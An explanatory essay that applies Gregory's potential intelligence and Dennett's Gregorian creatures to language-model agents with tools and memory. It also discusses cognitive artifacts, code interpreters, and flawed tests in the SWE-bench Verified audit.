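# Gregorian creatures, mind tools and language-model agents with external memory

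## What are potential intelligence, Gregorian creatures and language-model agents?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "Gregorian creature" for a creature that thinks better because it has taken in tools for thinking from its culture. Words are the main example, and others include numerals, maps and written procedures. Dennett named these creatures after Richard Gregory (1923–2010), a British psychologist of perception at the University of Bristol. Gregory held that a well-designed tool contains intelligence that someone else has already exercised, and that anyone who uses the tool gains part of it.

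In recent years engineers have built language-model agents by connecting language models, which are programs that continue a piece of text, to software that lets them run code, search for information, keep notes and store procedures for later. These agents look like machine versions of Dennett's Gregorian creatures, and experiments can partly settle whether the resemblance is more than superficial.

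### Gregory's scissors

Scissors are a product of intelligence, because somebody had to work out that two blades on a pivot will cut cloth along a line, and other people then improved the shape. Gregory observed that they are also a source of intelligence. With scissors, a person who has never thought about how cutting works can make a clean edge quickly and safely, which they might not manage with a loose blade. The example comes from Gregory's *Mind in Science* (1981), as reported in Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Dennett calls the scissors an "endower of intelligence" and says they give their user a safer and swifter route to Smart Moves, his label for actions that serve a creature better than the alternatives open to it.

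Gregory applied the idea to mental tools as well as physical ones. The contents list on the bookseller BooksRun's page for *Mind in Science* has "Hand Tools" and "Mind Tools" as neighbouring headings in the same chapter, and Dennett reports that Gregory's mind tools were mainly words.

What does a tool contain, though, that deserves the name of intelligence? Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, came at the matter through a small paradox. People who know a lot seem especially intelligent. Yet the more a person knows, the less intelligence a given problem demands of them, because they can recall an answer that others would have to work out. Gregory resolved this by separating two senses of the word. In one sense intelligence is the active processing of information, the sort that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. In the other it is a stock of available answers,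 as in "military intelligence". He called the stock potential intelligence and the processing kinetic intelligence. (One sentence of the paper lists the two names in the opposite order from the two senses, but the next sentence makes plain which is which.)

The names "potential intelligence" and "kinetic intelligence" come from physics. A weight on a high shelf has potential energy because somebody did the work of lifting it there, and that energy becomes kinetic when the weight falls. Likewise, a person who has learned that seven eights are fifty-six has the answer stored and needs hardly any kinetic intelligence to give it, while a person who has to add up the eights needs a fair amount. Scissors also hold potential intelligence, but outside the head, so Dennett calls it "external potential intelligence".

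Gregory called the analogy with potential energy imperfect. Energy is conserved, so a falling weight loses potential energy as it gains speed, and somebody has to lift it before it can fall again. Knowledge isn't used up in this way. A thousand cooks can follow one recipe and the recipe is still whole. Gregory allowed one exception, secret knowledge, which loses value as people use it. This difference between knowledge and energy matters more for what follows than the analogy does, because it means that one good solution can serve an unlimited number of later users with little more work than copying it.

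Gregory held that kinetic intelligence produces potential intelligence, through discovery and testing. A 1987 essay in his list of publications is titled "Intelligence based on knowledge – knowledge based on intelligence", which describes the dependence in both directions. Dennett uses the terms slightly more loosely. He comes close to equating kinetic intelligence with the Smart Move itself, whereas for Gregory it is the processing that leads to the move. Gregory's version is more useful for deciding who, or what, did the work.

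He used the distinction mainly to explain vision, where he also showed how stored answers can cause errors. A viewer who looks with both eyes into the hollow side of a mask sees an ordinary face, with the nose pointing outwards, until they come within about a metre of it. The viewer's knowledge that faces are convex overrides the shading, the shadows and the depth signals from the two eyes. The illusion weakens when the mask is upside down, which makes it a less typical face, but it persists when the viewer has been told about it. The visual system errs here by applying a stored answer that suits nearly every face to a hollow one.

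Gregory expected the same division to matter for machines. In the 1997 paper he suggested that artificial intelligence might have advanced slowly because researchers had failed to see how much stored knowledge, or "artificial potential intelligence", computer vision would need. In *The future*, an interview recorded in June 2006, he admitted that his hopes of forty years earlier had been naive, but he was still hopeful. He wanted programs that would condense past experience into "chunks of knowledge" and use these, along with estimates of probability, to interpret new input.

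In another part of the same conversation, *What we should learn at school and artificial intelligence*, Gregory compared such machines with a carpenter's chisels and saws, which extend the hands because they differ from hands. He thought that technology would extend thinking in the same way, and said he would like to plug French into his brain before a trip to France. In all of these examples a human uses the tool, but in a language-model agent the user is a program, which is itself technology. Dennett's account of what tools did for animals helps explain what that might involve.

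### Dennett's four creatures

Dennett put Gregory's idea at the top of a scheme he called the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Creatures on each floor find better moves, more efficiently, than those on the floor below. He admitted that the scheme was a gross simplification, and he did not intend the floors as dated stages in the history of life.

Darwinian creatures are at the lowest level. Mutation and recombination of genes produce them blindly, and those whose inborn design works survive. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, can also change within a lifetime. They try actions and tend to repeat those that bring a reward signal. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions in some kind of inner environment and discard the bad ones, which, as Popper put it, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures do this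 too, but their inner environment also contains tools that other members of their culture designed.

Skinnerian creatures are a subset of Darwinian creatures, Popperian creatures are a subset of Skinnerian ones, and Gregorian creatures are a subset of Popperian ones. Humans belong to all four groups because they have inborn wiring, habits shaped by reward, the ability to think before acting, and language.

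Popperian and Gregorian creatures differ in where they get their information. An inner test is useful only if it draws on accurate information about the outer world; otherwise it is no better than chance. A Popperian animal may inherit this information or collect it. Rats that had wandered through a maze with no food in it later found food there much faster than rats new to the maze, so they had evidently learned the layout without a reward. But each rat had to explore the maze itself, whereas a Gregorian creature can use what others have learned. Dennett bases this on a point he draws from Darwin, that making a new design takes much more work than copying an old one. Few people could reinvent the wheel, but they don't have to, because their culture already has the design.

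Some wild chimpanzees catch termites by pushing a roughly prepared stick deep into the nest, pulling it out quickly and stripping off the insects that cling to it. Other chimpanzee groups have never discovered this method, so termites remain an untapped food source for them. Dennett concludes that tool use is a two-way sign of intelligence. It takes some intelligence to recognise and maintain a tool, and more to make one, but the tool also gives intelligence to those lucky enough to receive it. The more information went into the tool's design, the more intelligence it gives. A termite stick ranks far below a pair of scissors by this measure, and Dennett places words near the top.

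Words make it possible to think about thinking. Dennett describes each floor of the tower by the question its inhabitants might ask. A Skinnerian creature asks what to do next and learns the answer by trial and error. A Popperian creature first asks what to think about next. A Gregorian creature learns from other people's experience how to think better about what to think about next, and Dennett sees no fixed limit to further layers of reflection. He warns that the questions are figurative, since rats and pigeons don't put them into words. In the same passage, he says that mind tools improve both the part of a mind that proposes moves and the part that rejects bad ones.

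Readers have interpreted the Gregorian stage, the top floor of Dennett's tower, in different ways. In *Towering inference* (1996), a review of Dennett's book in Times Higher Education, the Oxford pharmacologist Susan Greenfield described it as the ability to see a meaning in objects beyond their physical properties, which a brain needs in order to generalise from garden shears to nail scissors. A creature could in principle have this power of abstraction in isolation, whereas Dennett's definition requires a culture and a transfer of designs from one mind to another. The difference affects how one would assess a machine. One would test how well it generalises under Greenfield's description, but under Dennett's one would ask what it has taken over from others and whether it thinks better as a result.

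Greenfield objected mainly that height in the tower measures agility in solving problems and leaves out feeling. A skier or a dancer absorbed in the moment may be fully conscious while doing very little that would place them on the upper floors. She was right about what the tower measures. She also saw that such a scheme might transfer fairly easily to synthetic devices because it leaves feeling out. We can therefore ask whether an agent resembles a Gregorian creature without taking a view on whether it is conscious.

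### The parts of an agent

A language-model agent is built around a language model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the function computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, ordinary software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training first adjusts the weights until the function predicts large amounts of existing text well, then usually adjusts them further through rounds of practice and correction. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so even solving a hard problem does not change them. Unless some record is kept elsewhere, the model will have to solve the same problem from scratch next time.

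The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time. It holds the instructions, the user's request, any documents and everything the model has written so far on the task. Many current models can fit hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for a long book or several, but this is still small compared with a company's whole code base. Information that is in neither the weights nor the context window does not affect what the model writes next.

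A model by itself only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies the inputs, such as a file to open or a command to run. The tool call does nothing until the harness, the ordinary software around the model, recognises it and runs it. The harness also copies the results into the context window, drops or condenses old material when the window fills up, and determines when to stop.

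External memory is information stored outside the model's weights and context window that the agent can read and write across tasks. It can range from a text file of notes to a searchable database. When it holds reusable programs or written procedures that the agent can look up and call, it is usually known as a skill library.

### One task, step by step

Suppose an online shop gives 5 per cent off any order of ten items or more. A customer who buys exactly ten items at £10 each should pay £95, but the shop's program charges £100. The shop's programmer writes a test that shows the fault and asks an agent to repair it.

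The harness first assembles the opening context, which includes some general instructions, descriptions of three tools (for reading files, editing files and running commands), the programmer's request, and a page of notes from external memory. An agent wrote the notes during an earlier job, recording that the pricing rules are in pricing.py and that the tests fail unless a sample database is running.

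The model now uses its weights to process this text and writes a tool call to start the sample database and run the tests. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the context. Forty-one tests pass, and one fails because it expected 95.00 and got 100.00. This completes one turn of the loop, and the model runs again on a context that now also includes its tool call and the result.

On the second turn the model requests pricing.py, and the harness copies the file into the model's input. One line grants the discount when the quantity is greater than ten. On the third turn the model writes an edit that changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and the harness applies the edit to the file on disk. On the fourth turn the model runs the tests again, and all forty-two pass. It then uses the editing tool again to add a line to the notes saying that the shop's discount thresholds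 include the threshold number itself. Finally, it writes a short message to the programmer with no tool call, which signals the harness to stop.

A little notation shows what has changed and what has not. Write θ for the weights, c_t for the context at turn t and m for the external memory. At each turn the model draws an output a_t from the probability distribution p_θ(a | c_t). If a_t is a tool call, the harness carries it out and obtains a result o_t, and the next context is

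c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t),

which the harness shortens if it has grown too long. The memory m changes only when a tool call writes to it, and it affects the model only when the harness copies some of it into the context. The weights θ have no subscript t because they are the same at every turn. Once the task is over the harness can throw the context away. The repaired file remains, and so does the new line in the notes.

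Gregory's terms fit this example fairly well. The weights hold potential intelligence because they reflect much of what people have written about programming, including how often they confuse "more than ten" with "ten or more". The test, where the programmer has already written down the right answer, and the notes hold some too. The kinetic intelligence is the processing that connected a wrong total with one comparison sign. The test and the notes made this a small step. Without them, the search would have been longer and its result less certain, as Gregory's account predicts, because the more intelligence is stored, the less has to be worked out. Stored knowledge can also mislead, as it does in Gregory's hollow mask example. If a colleague moves the pricing rules to another file next month and doesn't update the notes, the next agent to read the notes will start in the wrong place.

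The comparison with Dennett's creature is harder to make. A child who learns to count can go on counting without paper, because the numerals have become part of how the child thinks. The agent's notes and tools stay outside θ, and a model that loses access to them has only the abilities it had before. But unlike an animal that has yet to learn its first word, the model was trained on text that is itself a product of culture, full of words, methods and worked examples, so its weights already held much of what culture offers before any engineer attached a tool. Whatever the tools and memory contribute comes on top of that, and it could turn out to be large or small. Culture gave Gregorian creatures designs they did not have to invent, better ways of thinking and, if Dennett is right, room for further improvement with no visible end. Does adding tools and memory to a language model do the same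 for it?

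## How do words, marks and paper improve thinking?

Dennett argues that mind tools improve both parts of a human problem-solver, the generator that proposes moves and the tester that rejects bad ones. Every creature in his tower has some version of both. In evolution, for example, mutation produces new variants and early death removes the bad ones.

Some arithmetic shows how the two parts depend on each other. Suppose that a problem-solver's proposals are right one time in five, and that it may make five of them. Without a tester it cannot tell which of the five to act on, so it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, as if it had made only one. With a perfect tester it succeeds whenever at least one proposal is right. If the proposals are independent of each other, the probability of that is

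1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 ≈ 0.67.

Doubling the quality of the proposals without adding the tester would raise success only to 40 per cent. Doing both would raise it to 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 per cent. Actual gains will be smaller because real testers make mistakes and real proposals tend to repeat the same error.

One tool often serves both parts. Dennett describes investigators who stick a pin in a map for every case of a disease. If the pins line up along a water main, the investigators have a hypothesis they would probably have missed in a list of addresses. They can then check a rival idea on the same map, for instance by comparing the pins with the postman's route.

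People can also use words to examine their own thinking. Someone who writes down a plan can reread it and note that it looks too optimistic. The note is also in words, so they can then ask whether such notes are usually right, and how they would know. Dennett says that these reflections can pile up with "no fixed or discernible limit". He offers no evidence about how many layers people manage or how many of them help, and further reflection may leave the plan unchanged.

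### Marks, string and long multiplication

Dennett doubts that brain size explains much of the difference in intelligence between humans and other animals. He calls human brains "modestly larger" than those of our nearest relatives, which understates the difference, since they are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains. But he points out that some dolphins and whales have brains at least as large as ours. He attributes our greater intelligence mostly to offloading, the habit of moving parts of a mental task into the surroundings.

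Suppose a house key could be in any of several thousand shoeboxes. Opening the same box twice wastes time, but nobody can remember which of thousands of similar boxes they have already opened. Dennett's solution is to put a check mark on each box after looking inside and open only unmarked boxes. The searcher then only has to look for a mark, which is much easier than remembering. If the boxes stand in a row that nobody will disturb, the searcher can work from left to right without marks.

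The searcher has to recognise the mark as their own, so a faint smudge or a bumped corner, which could be accidental, would not do. They also have to remember what the mark is for. People who tie a string round a finger as a reminder sometimes notice it later and cannot recall why they tied it, because the reason was stored only in their memory.

Useful marks can arise even without anyone understanding them. Dennett reports an experiment by the roboticist Philippe Gaussier with robots slightly smaller than hockey pucks. The robots steered away from walls and carried wire hooks on their backs. The hooks snagged small wooden pegs scattered over the table, and the pegs came loose when a robot swerved. The robots treated two or more pegs side by side as a piece of wall. They soon lined up all the pegs into connected walls, which they followed instead of wandering at random.

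Paper is a more powerful aid than a check mark because it can hold the intermediate results of a long procedure. Dennett asks how much 217 times 436 is, and remarks that nobody would try it without pencil and paper except as a stunt. On paper it takes three short multiplications and one addition:

```
      217
    × 436
    -----
     1302     217 × 6
     6510     217 × 30
    86800     217 × 400
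    -----
    94612
```

Each row of a long multiplication stores a partial product that the person would otherwise have to remember while working out the next. Dennett points out that the layout also guides the person through the procedure, because the position of each digit is a cue for the next step. To see this, he suggests writing the partial results on separate slips of paper and scattering them. All the numbers are still there, but the calculation becomes noticeably harder.

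Long multiplication helps a person generate an answer, while casting out nines, an old trick that Dennett does not discuss, only helps test one. To check that 217 × 436 is 94,612, a person adds the digits of each number until a single digit is left. 217 gives 10 and then 1, and 436 gives 13 and then 4. One times four is four, so the digits of the product should also reduce to 4, and those of 94,612 do (22, then 4). A mistaken answer of 94,512 would reduce to 3, which reveals the error. The trick misses some errors, such as 94,621, where two digits are swapped.

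In Dennett's most striking case, some old people who move from home to a hospital seem quite demented there, unable to feed, dress or wash themselves, yet manage well when they return home. He explains that over the years they have filled their homes with landmarks and triggers for habits, which show them where the food is and how to get dressed. Taking them away from home, he concludes, is "literally separating them from large parts of their minds". Offloading is a plausible part of the explanation, but Dennett presents the case as a common observation and gives no controlled comparison. Illness, drugs and broken sleep can also temporarily confuse old people in a hospital.

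### How words become tools

Dennett, who says he is speculating, suggests that children start using words before they understand them, and that this use helps them learn to think. A mother says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and to the child this is mainly a familiar noise that goes with stoves. The child starts to make the noise too when approaching the stove, and at other times for fun. Dennett calls this early stage "semi-understood self-commentary". With repetition, the word becomes a fixed point in memory to which other memories of stoves and warnings can attach. Later the child can stop saying the word aloud but keep it as a label, and when the label comes to mind away from the stove, the child can think about the label.

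Labels matter in Dennett's account because they let knowledge move from one use to another. A newly hatched cuckoo efficiently pushes the other eggs out of the nest, but it can't use whatever know-how this takes for anything else. Dennett quotes the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who describe such knowledge as being in the system but not yet available to it. Words make knowledge available to the system, and they also make it quick to pass on. Experimenters may spend hundreds of hours training a rat or a monkey on a new task, but they can usually tell a human volunteer what they want and allow a few minutes of practice.

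### Practice and dependence

Dennett claims that the more data and devices people put outside their heads, the more they depend on them. He thinks most of us would be at least as disabled without our tools as short-sighted people are without their glasses. But he also claims that handling external objects makes people familiar with them, and that with enough practice people can solve the same problems in their heads. As an example, he invites readers to put the words of a sentence into alphabetical order without writing anything down. A person who has sorted many written lists can do this, slowly, by picturing a list.

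Whether people still perform better once a tool is taken away seems to depend on the tool. According to an account of his view published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the complexity scientist David Krakauer distinguishes complementary cognitive artifacts from competitive ones. The abacus is complementary, because people who have mastered it can later calculate about as well on an imagined one. A competitive artifact improves performance while in use, but leaves its users no better without it than they were before, and possibly worse.

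### Five tests for a Gregorian user

The following five tests for whether a creature counts as Gregorian are an interpretation of Dennett's text, because he gives no such list himself. They apply to any user of tools, living or not.

1. The user inherits tools that others designed.
2. The tools improve what it proposes.
3. The tools improve how it checks its proposals.
4. The user can examine the tools themselves and improve them.
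5. Practice with the tools changes what it can do without them.

The first test comes from Dennett's contrast with Popperian animals, which have to gather their own information or be born with it. Passing only this test means little, because a chimpanzee that learned termite fishing from its group would pass, and Dennett does not count chimpanzees as Gregorian creatures on that basis. The second and third tests restate his claim about generators and testers. The fourth draws on his remarks that people have improved the mind tools they passed on, and that a Gregorian creature's representations become objects it can study, turn upside down and adjust.

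The fifth test is the least secure. Its wording allows for both of Dennett's claims about practice, since a user who has become dependent has also changed. Failing it for one tool would also hardly disqualify anyone, because plenty of people use a calculator for decades without getting better at mental arithmetic. All five tests are matters of degree, and a user can do well on some and badly on others.

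### Does a tool strengthen the mind or change the task?

A twelve-year-old with a pencil will do better at remembering a long list of words than a college student who has to rely on memory alone. In *Cultural Amplifiers Reconsidered*, the psychologists Cole and Griffin (1980) argued that the pencil changes how she does the task rather than amplifying her memory. An electronic amplifier makes a weak signal stronger without altering its shape. The pencil changes nearly every step between being given the list and reporting it, because the girl writes the words down and reads them out, while the student rehearses them and tries to recall them.

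Michael Cole had used the psychologist Jerome Bruner's phrase "cultural amplifier" in an article they wrote together in 1971, but he grew uncomfortable with it when a later researcher built a doctoral thesis on it. He preferred the idea of a functional system, which the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria had taken from the physiologist Peter Anokhin. Such a system has a constant goal and replaceable parts. Breathing, for example, always has to get oxygen into the blood, but if the diaphragm fails, the muscles between the ribs take over. On this view, a tool is a new part of the system, and adding it changes how the other parts work together.

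Saying that writing "amplifies" a general power of thought implies that people who cannot write have less of that power, and that whole cultures can be ranked by it. Cole and Griffin found that Luria himself fell into this language when he described the effects of schooling and collective farming in Central Asia in the early 1930s, although his own theory was about changes in kind rather than degree.

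Cole and Griffin also objected that psychologists often study the effects of literacy by taking away people's writing materials and looking for a difference that remains. Rifle hunters kill more deer than bow hunters, but nobody would conclude that they are better killers when neither has a weapon. In one example that Cole and Griffin take from other researchers, people had to judge whether seeding clouds causes rain. One group heard about the cases one at a time, learning for each whether the clouds were seeded and whether it rained, and fewer than one in five drew the correct conclusion. Nearly everyone in another group, who saw the same information in a two-by-two table, got it right. The people who failed were educated adults who had presumably used tables before, but their education did not help them much without a table in front of them.

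Written records can still be inaccurate when people make them from memory. Roy D'Andrade studied observers who rated how friendly or aggressive the members of a small group were. Observers who filled in the form while they watched gave accurate ratings. After a short delay, their ratings followed the meanings of the words on the form more closely than the people's actual behavior. An observer who has rated somebody as helpful tends to rate them as friendly too, because the two words have similar meanings.

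Evidence from a memory test counts against the idea that literacy causes a general change in how people process information when they have no text in front of them. In the test, which Cole and Griffin describe, people hear that a canary is in a cage and that the cage is on a table. Both children and college students later "recognise" the sentence that the canary is on the table, though nobody said it to them. In Liberia, Cole's group found that adults who could read made this mistake as often as adults who could not. The result doesn't rule out narrower effects of literacy, and Cole and Griffin accept that its benefits are not wholly confined to school tasks.

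Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, reached a similar position by studying design. In 1991 he introduced the term "cognitive artifact" for an artificial device that maintains, displays or operates on information (Giardino, 2025, *Cognitive Artifacts*). Norman argued that such a device improves performance by changing the task, without changing the user's own abilities. The increase in capacity belongs to the person, the task and the device together. In *Things that make us smart*, he wrote that people overrate the unaided mind and that the mind's real powers come from external aids.

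Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigators and airline crews, made the same point about the shopping list. In Giardino's summary, the list helps the shopper do a memory task by using other skills, such as reading, and leaves the shopper's memory unchanged. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) added that the physical surroundings in which people think do more than supply extra memory for the same processes. A passage that McCarty quoted to colleagues in the digital humanities concludes that the expert is the person and the technology taken as one system.

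Gregory's claim survives most of this objection. He held that a tool stores work someone has already done, so its user needs less intelligence on the spot. The cloud-seeding table is a good example, because whoever drew it up had already counted the cases. In Dennett's shoebox example, the task also changes, since a person can look for a check mark instead of remembering. The objection does rule out a careless reading of the scissors example, that users remain more intelligent after putting the scissors away, but Gregory's theory does not require this. Dennett's claim about practice does imply that users can keep something after they put a tool away, and the imaginary abacus suggests that he is right about some tools.

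The potential intelligence in a tool also depends on its user and surroundings. Hutchins pointed out that an artifact is useful only together with the knowledge of how to use it. Cole and Griffin mention the wheel, which people in ancient Mexico used in children's games and perhaps in rituals. Because ancient Mexico had no beasts of burden, the wheel did little for transport there, although it transformed transport elsewhere.

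### A with-and-without measure

The dispute over amplification suggests a simple way to measure what a tool contributes. Let the same user attempt the same tasks with the tool and without it. Write S₁ for the rate of success with the tool and S₀ for the rate without. The gain is

G = S₁ − S₀.

In the cloud-seeding study, S₀ was below 20 per cent. If "nearly all" means about 95 per cent, the gain from the table was more than 75 percentage points. The study compared two groups rather than testing the same people twice, because someone who has worked out the answer with a table will remember it when the table is gone. Experiments on humans therefore need separate groups or matched sets of tasks. A language model with fixed weights and an empty context window retains nothing from an earlier attempt, so experimenters can give it the identical task with and without its tools. Its outputs vary by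 chance, so each condition needs repeated runs.

A positive G says nothing about whether anything inside the user has changed, which suits both sides of the argument over amplifiers. It can also mislead anyone who ignores what happens to S₀. Suppose that a class of pupils solves 90 per cent of a set of sums with a tool and 40 per cent without. Some of them then spend a year with an abacus and some with a calculator. The figures are invented:

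| | With the tool (S₁) | Without it (S₀) | Gain (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| After a year with an abacus | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| After a year with a calculator | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

The calculator now has the larger gain, but only because the pupils who use it have become worse at arithmetic. The abacus has the smaller gain because its users have learned to manage without it. The fifth test therefore requires comparing S₀ before and after practice. S₀ rose by 30 points for the abacus group and fell by 20 for the calculator group.

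G also doesn't distinguish the second test from the third, because a tool that suggests better answers can produce the same gain as one that catches more bad answers. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to record how often the first proposal is right and how many wrong proposals the user rejects before settling on an answer.

A finding that marks don't help also needs careful interpretation. Dennett reports an experiment by the biologist Russell Balda and his colleagues on Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury seeds in many places and dig them up later. The birds leave a mess at each place they have emptied, which might work like a check mark on a shoebox. The researchers erased the mess in one condition and left it in the other, and the birds did not do significantly better when it was left. Perhaps they do not use such marks, or perhaps they had little reason to, since a wasted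 visit took a well-fed laboratory bird only a few seconds. Balda regarded the experiments as inconclusive.

### Dennett's later account and its critics

Dennett returned to the four creatures in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) and put more weight on the distinction between competence and comprehension. A creature can do something well without understanding why it works, and he advised against crediting an animal with comprehension wherever competence would explain its behaviour. In his account, words spread like viruses, by getting people to repeat them, and the ones that also help their users tend to last. A word may draw attention to something a person could do but had not noticed. Someone who keeps hearing "hammer" when people are joining pieces of wood will start to see what a hammer is for. Full comprehension comes late and, as far as Dennett could tell, only in humans.

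*Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of the book, argues that Dennett's key concepts are so broad that the theory's empirical content is sometimes hard to pin down. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, is more sympathetic and raises more specific questions. One is what selects among a Popperian creature's inner trials if the creature does not check their results against the world and has no little person inside to judge them.

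Her other questions are about how words got started. She asks why human speech has done so little for dogs and some bonobos, which live surrounded by it. She also sees a problem with a prominent view that humans are set apart by their ability to attach words to abstract relations as well as to things. A creature can attach a word only to something it can already pick out, so if humans could pick out abstract relations before they had words, words cannot explain that ability. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan held in 1882 that language alone made human thought possible, but he had given up that view by 1894 for much the same reason.

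In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) conceded that he had skimped on the transitions between his creatures, which he called cartoons or caricatures of real kinds of minds. He also sketched an answer to the selection problem, suggesting that the first inner testers may have been crude feelings of attraction and aversion, which rank the options before the animal tries any of them. Rats, for example, can learn from a single bad experience to avoid a food by its smell. This aversion is a simple tester that needs no little person inside the rat to make the choice, but it is easy to fool because the rat relies on smell alone. Dennett thought people do something similar when they drop a hypothesis because they dislike the sound of it.

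He also replied that people learn to use words first and understand them gradually, and that the habits of cooperation that language relies on could have evolved along with it. He suggested that only humans took this path because something in their ancestors' social life may have favoured labels with many uses, in addition to simple signals such as alarm calls. This partly answers the chicken-and-egg problem about cooperation, but it does not directly address abstract relations, so Clatterbuck's objection stands on that point. However, her own notes include research in which animals that had acquired symbols became better at reasoning about relations, which gives Dennett some support. If so, a mind tool can help even a mind that did not evolve with it, although the animals needed human teachers to supply the symbols.

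As a creature acquires more tools, choosing the right one also becomes a problem. In *Comment on Spurrett*, Dennett (2018) agreed with the philosopher David Spurrett that a large repertoire is useless to a creature unless the best item for the occasion can take over at the right time. Dennett had made much the same point in 1996 using an image from Plato, who compared memory to an aviary whose owner has all the birds but still has to get the right one to come when it is needed.

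## What does a code interpreter add to a language model?

A code interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Given a line in a programming language such as Python, it carries out the instruction and prints the result. It is probably the easiest language-model tool to study by comparing results with and without it, because an experimenter can switch it off and change nothing else.

The model writes a short program inside a tool call, and the harness passes it to the interpreter. The interpreter usually runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where a faulty program can do little damage. Only the program's output, or the error message if it crashed, comes back into the context window. If the program works through a million cases but prints one number, the model receives only that number.

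A code interpreter guarantees only that a program runs as written, so if the model misreads the question, the program will give an exact answer to a different question. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper that compares language-model agents with brains, therefore overstates what the software outside the model does when it says that the model breaks the problem down and the software handles both execution and correctness.

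The idea dates from 2022 and 2023, when researchers introduced Program-aided Language Models (PAL) and Program of Thoughts. According to Hwang, Lee and Kang's *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), the model in these systems wrote a single program for the whole problem and could not react to the result. In later systems, the model writes and runs code repeatedly, so it can repair a program or build on an earlier output.

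### A calculator and a tester

What do the digits of 7²⁰ add up to? The number is 79,792,266,297,612,001, and the answer is 76. A model that works in text alone has to get all seventeen digits right and then add them, and one slip ruins the result. With an interpreter it can write

```
print(sum(int(d) for d in str(7**20)))
```

and read 76 from the output. The model still had to see that the task came down to a power, a string of digits and a sum. The interpreter did the multiplying and adding, using routines that programmers wrote and tested long ago. In Gregory's terms these routines are potential intelligence.

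The interpreter can also show that a proposal is wrong. Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises leap years, and somebody has supplied three tests: 2024 and 2000 are leap years, and 1900 is not. The model's first version counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, so it fails the test for 1900. The second version excludes years divisible by 100, but it fails the test for 2000 because years divisible by 400 are leap years. The third version includes those years and passes all three tests. The arithmetic was easy, and the interpreter helped by rejecting two plausible answers, which is the role Dennett gives to the tester.

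Some checks rule out more than others. An error message shows only that a program could not run to the end. A test also catches programs that run but give a wrong result, in the cases somebody thought to include. A proof checker is much stricter than either, because it accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It can still accept a valid proof of a statement that doesn't match the original question.

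A model can also call the interpreter and gain very little. Hwang and colleagues describe models that work out a number in words, get it wrong and copy it into the program as a fixed value, so the interpreter can't detect the mistake. They also complain that models often finish a solution in words and run code only to confirm it. This check seems less wasteful than they suggest if the program reaches the answer by a different route, because it could then expose an error.

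### When the test is wrong

The second leap-year function would have passed if nobody had tested the year 2000. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how often this happened in a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies had widely used to compare their models. Each problem describes a fault or missing feature in a real open-source project. The model edits the code without seeing the tests and gets credit only if its version passes all of them.

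OpenAI chose the 500 problems after three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. For the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). According to the article's summary, at least 82 have tests that reject correct solutions, but according to its more detailed account, the flaws are in the tests, the problem descriptions or both.

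In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests were too narrow. One task was to make a diagram-drawing program show variable types, but its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. Any solution that used another name failed immediately. In 26 problems, the tests were too wide. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others. The other seven problems had various other flaws.

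The 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set, because the audit covered problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are likely to be common among those. The 82 problems are about 16 per cent of the 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody re-examined the rest.

Scores on the same problems could also be too high. OpenAI found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the original solutions, evidently because those solutions were in their training data. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's own model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench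 Pro, which it has since audited in a similar way.

Because the models never saw these tests, the flaws distorted their scores but did not affect the programs they wrote. An agent that can run the tests would see the missing name `get_annotation` in the error message and could add it. But if a visible test required a wrong result, the agent might discard a correct program in order to pass.

The earlier example of a problem-solver with five proposals, each right one time in five, gives an idea of what a faulty tester costs. A perfect tester raised success from 20 to about 67 per cent. Suppose instead that the tester lets through a quarter of the wrong proposals, and the problem-solver hands in the first one that passes. Each proposal now has a 40 per cent chance of passing, and half of those that pass are right, so success is

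0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5) ≈ 0.46.

A tester that accepts no wrong proposals but rejects half of the right ones gives a chance of success of 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. Both are still much better than no tester. But these figures assume that the tester's mistakes vary from one proposal to the next. If a hidden test requires a name that the task doesn't mention, it rejects nearly every correct proposal, so more attempts hardly help.

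### Scores with and without tools

When a language model is tested with a code interpreter, the score measures how well the two work together. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, gives the example of someone who wants to use a language model as a maths tutor. They need to know whether the reliable answers they have heard about came from a model alone or from a model with a calculator, because they may be buying only one of the two.

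Few published comparisons isolate code from other tools. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems with and without a code interpreter, and allowed no other tool. They used a language model to select problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. Hwang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using five sets of competition problems. In the tool condition, they prompted the models to use Python but did not train them further.

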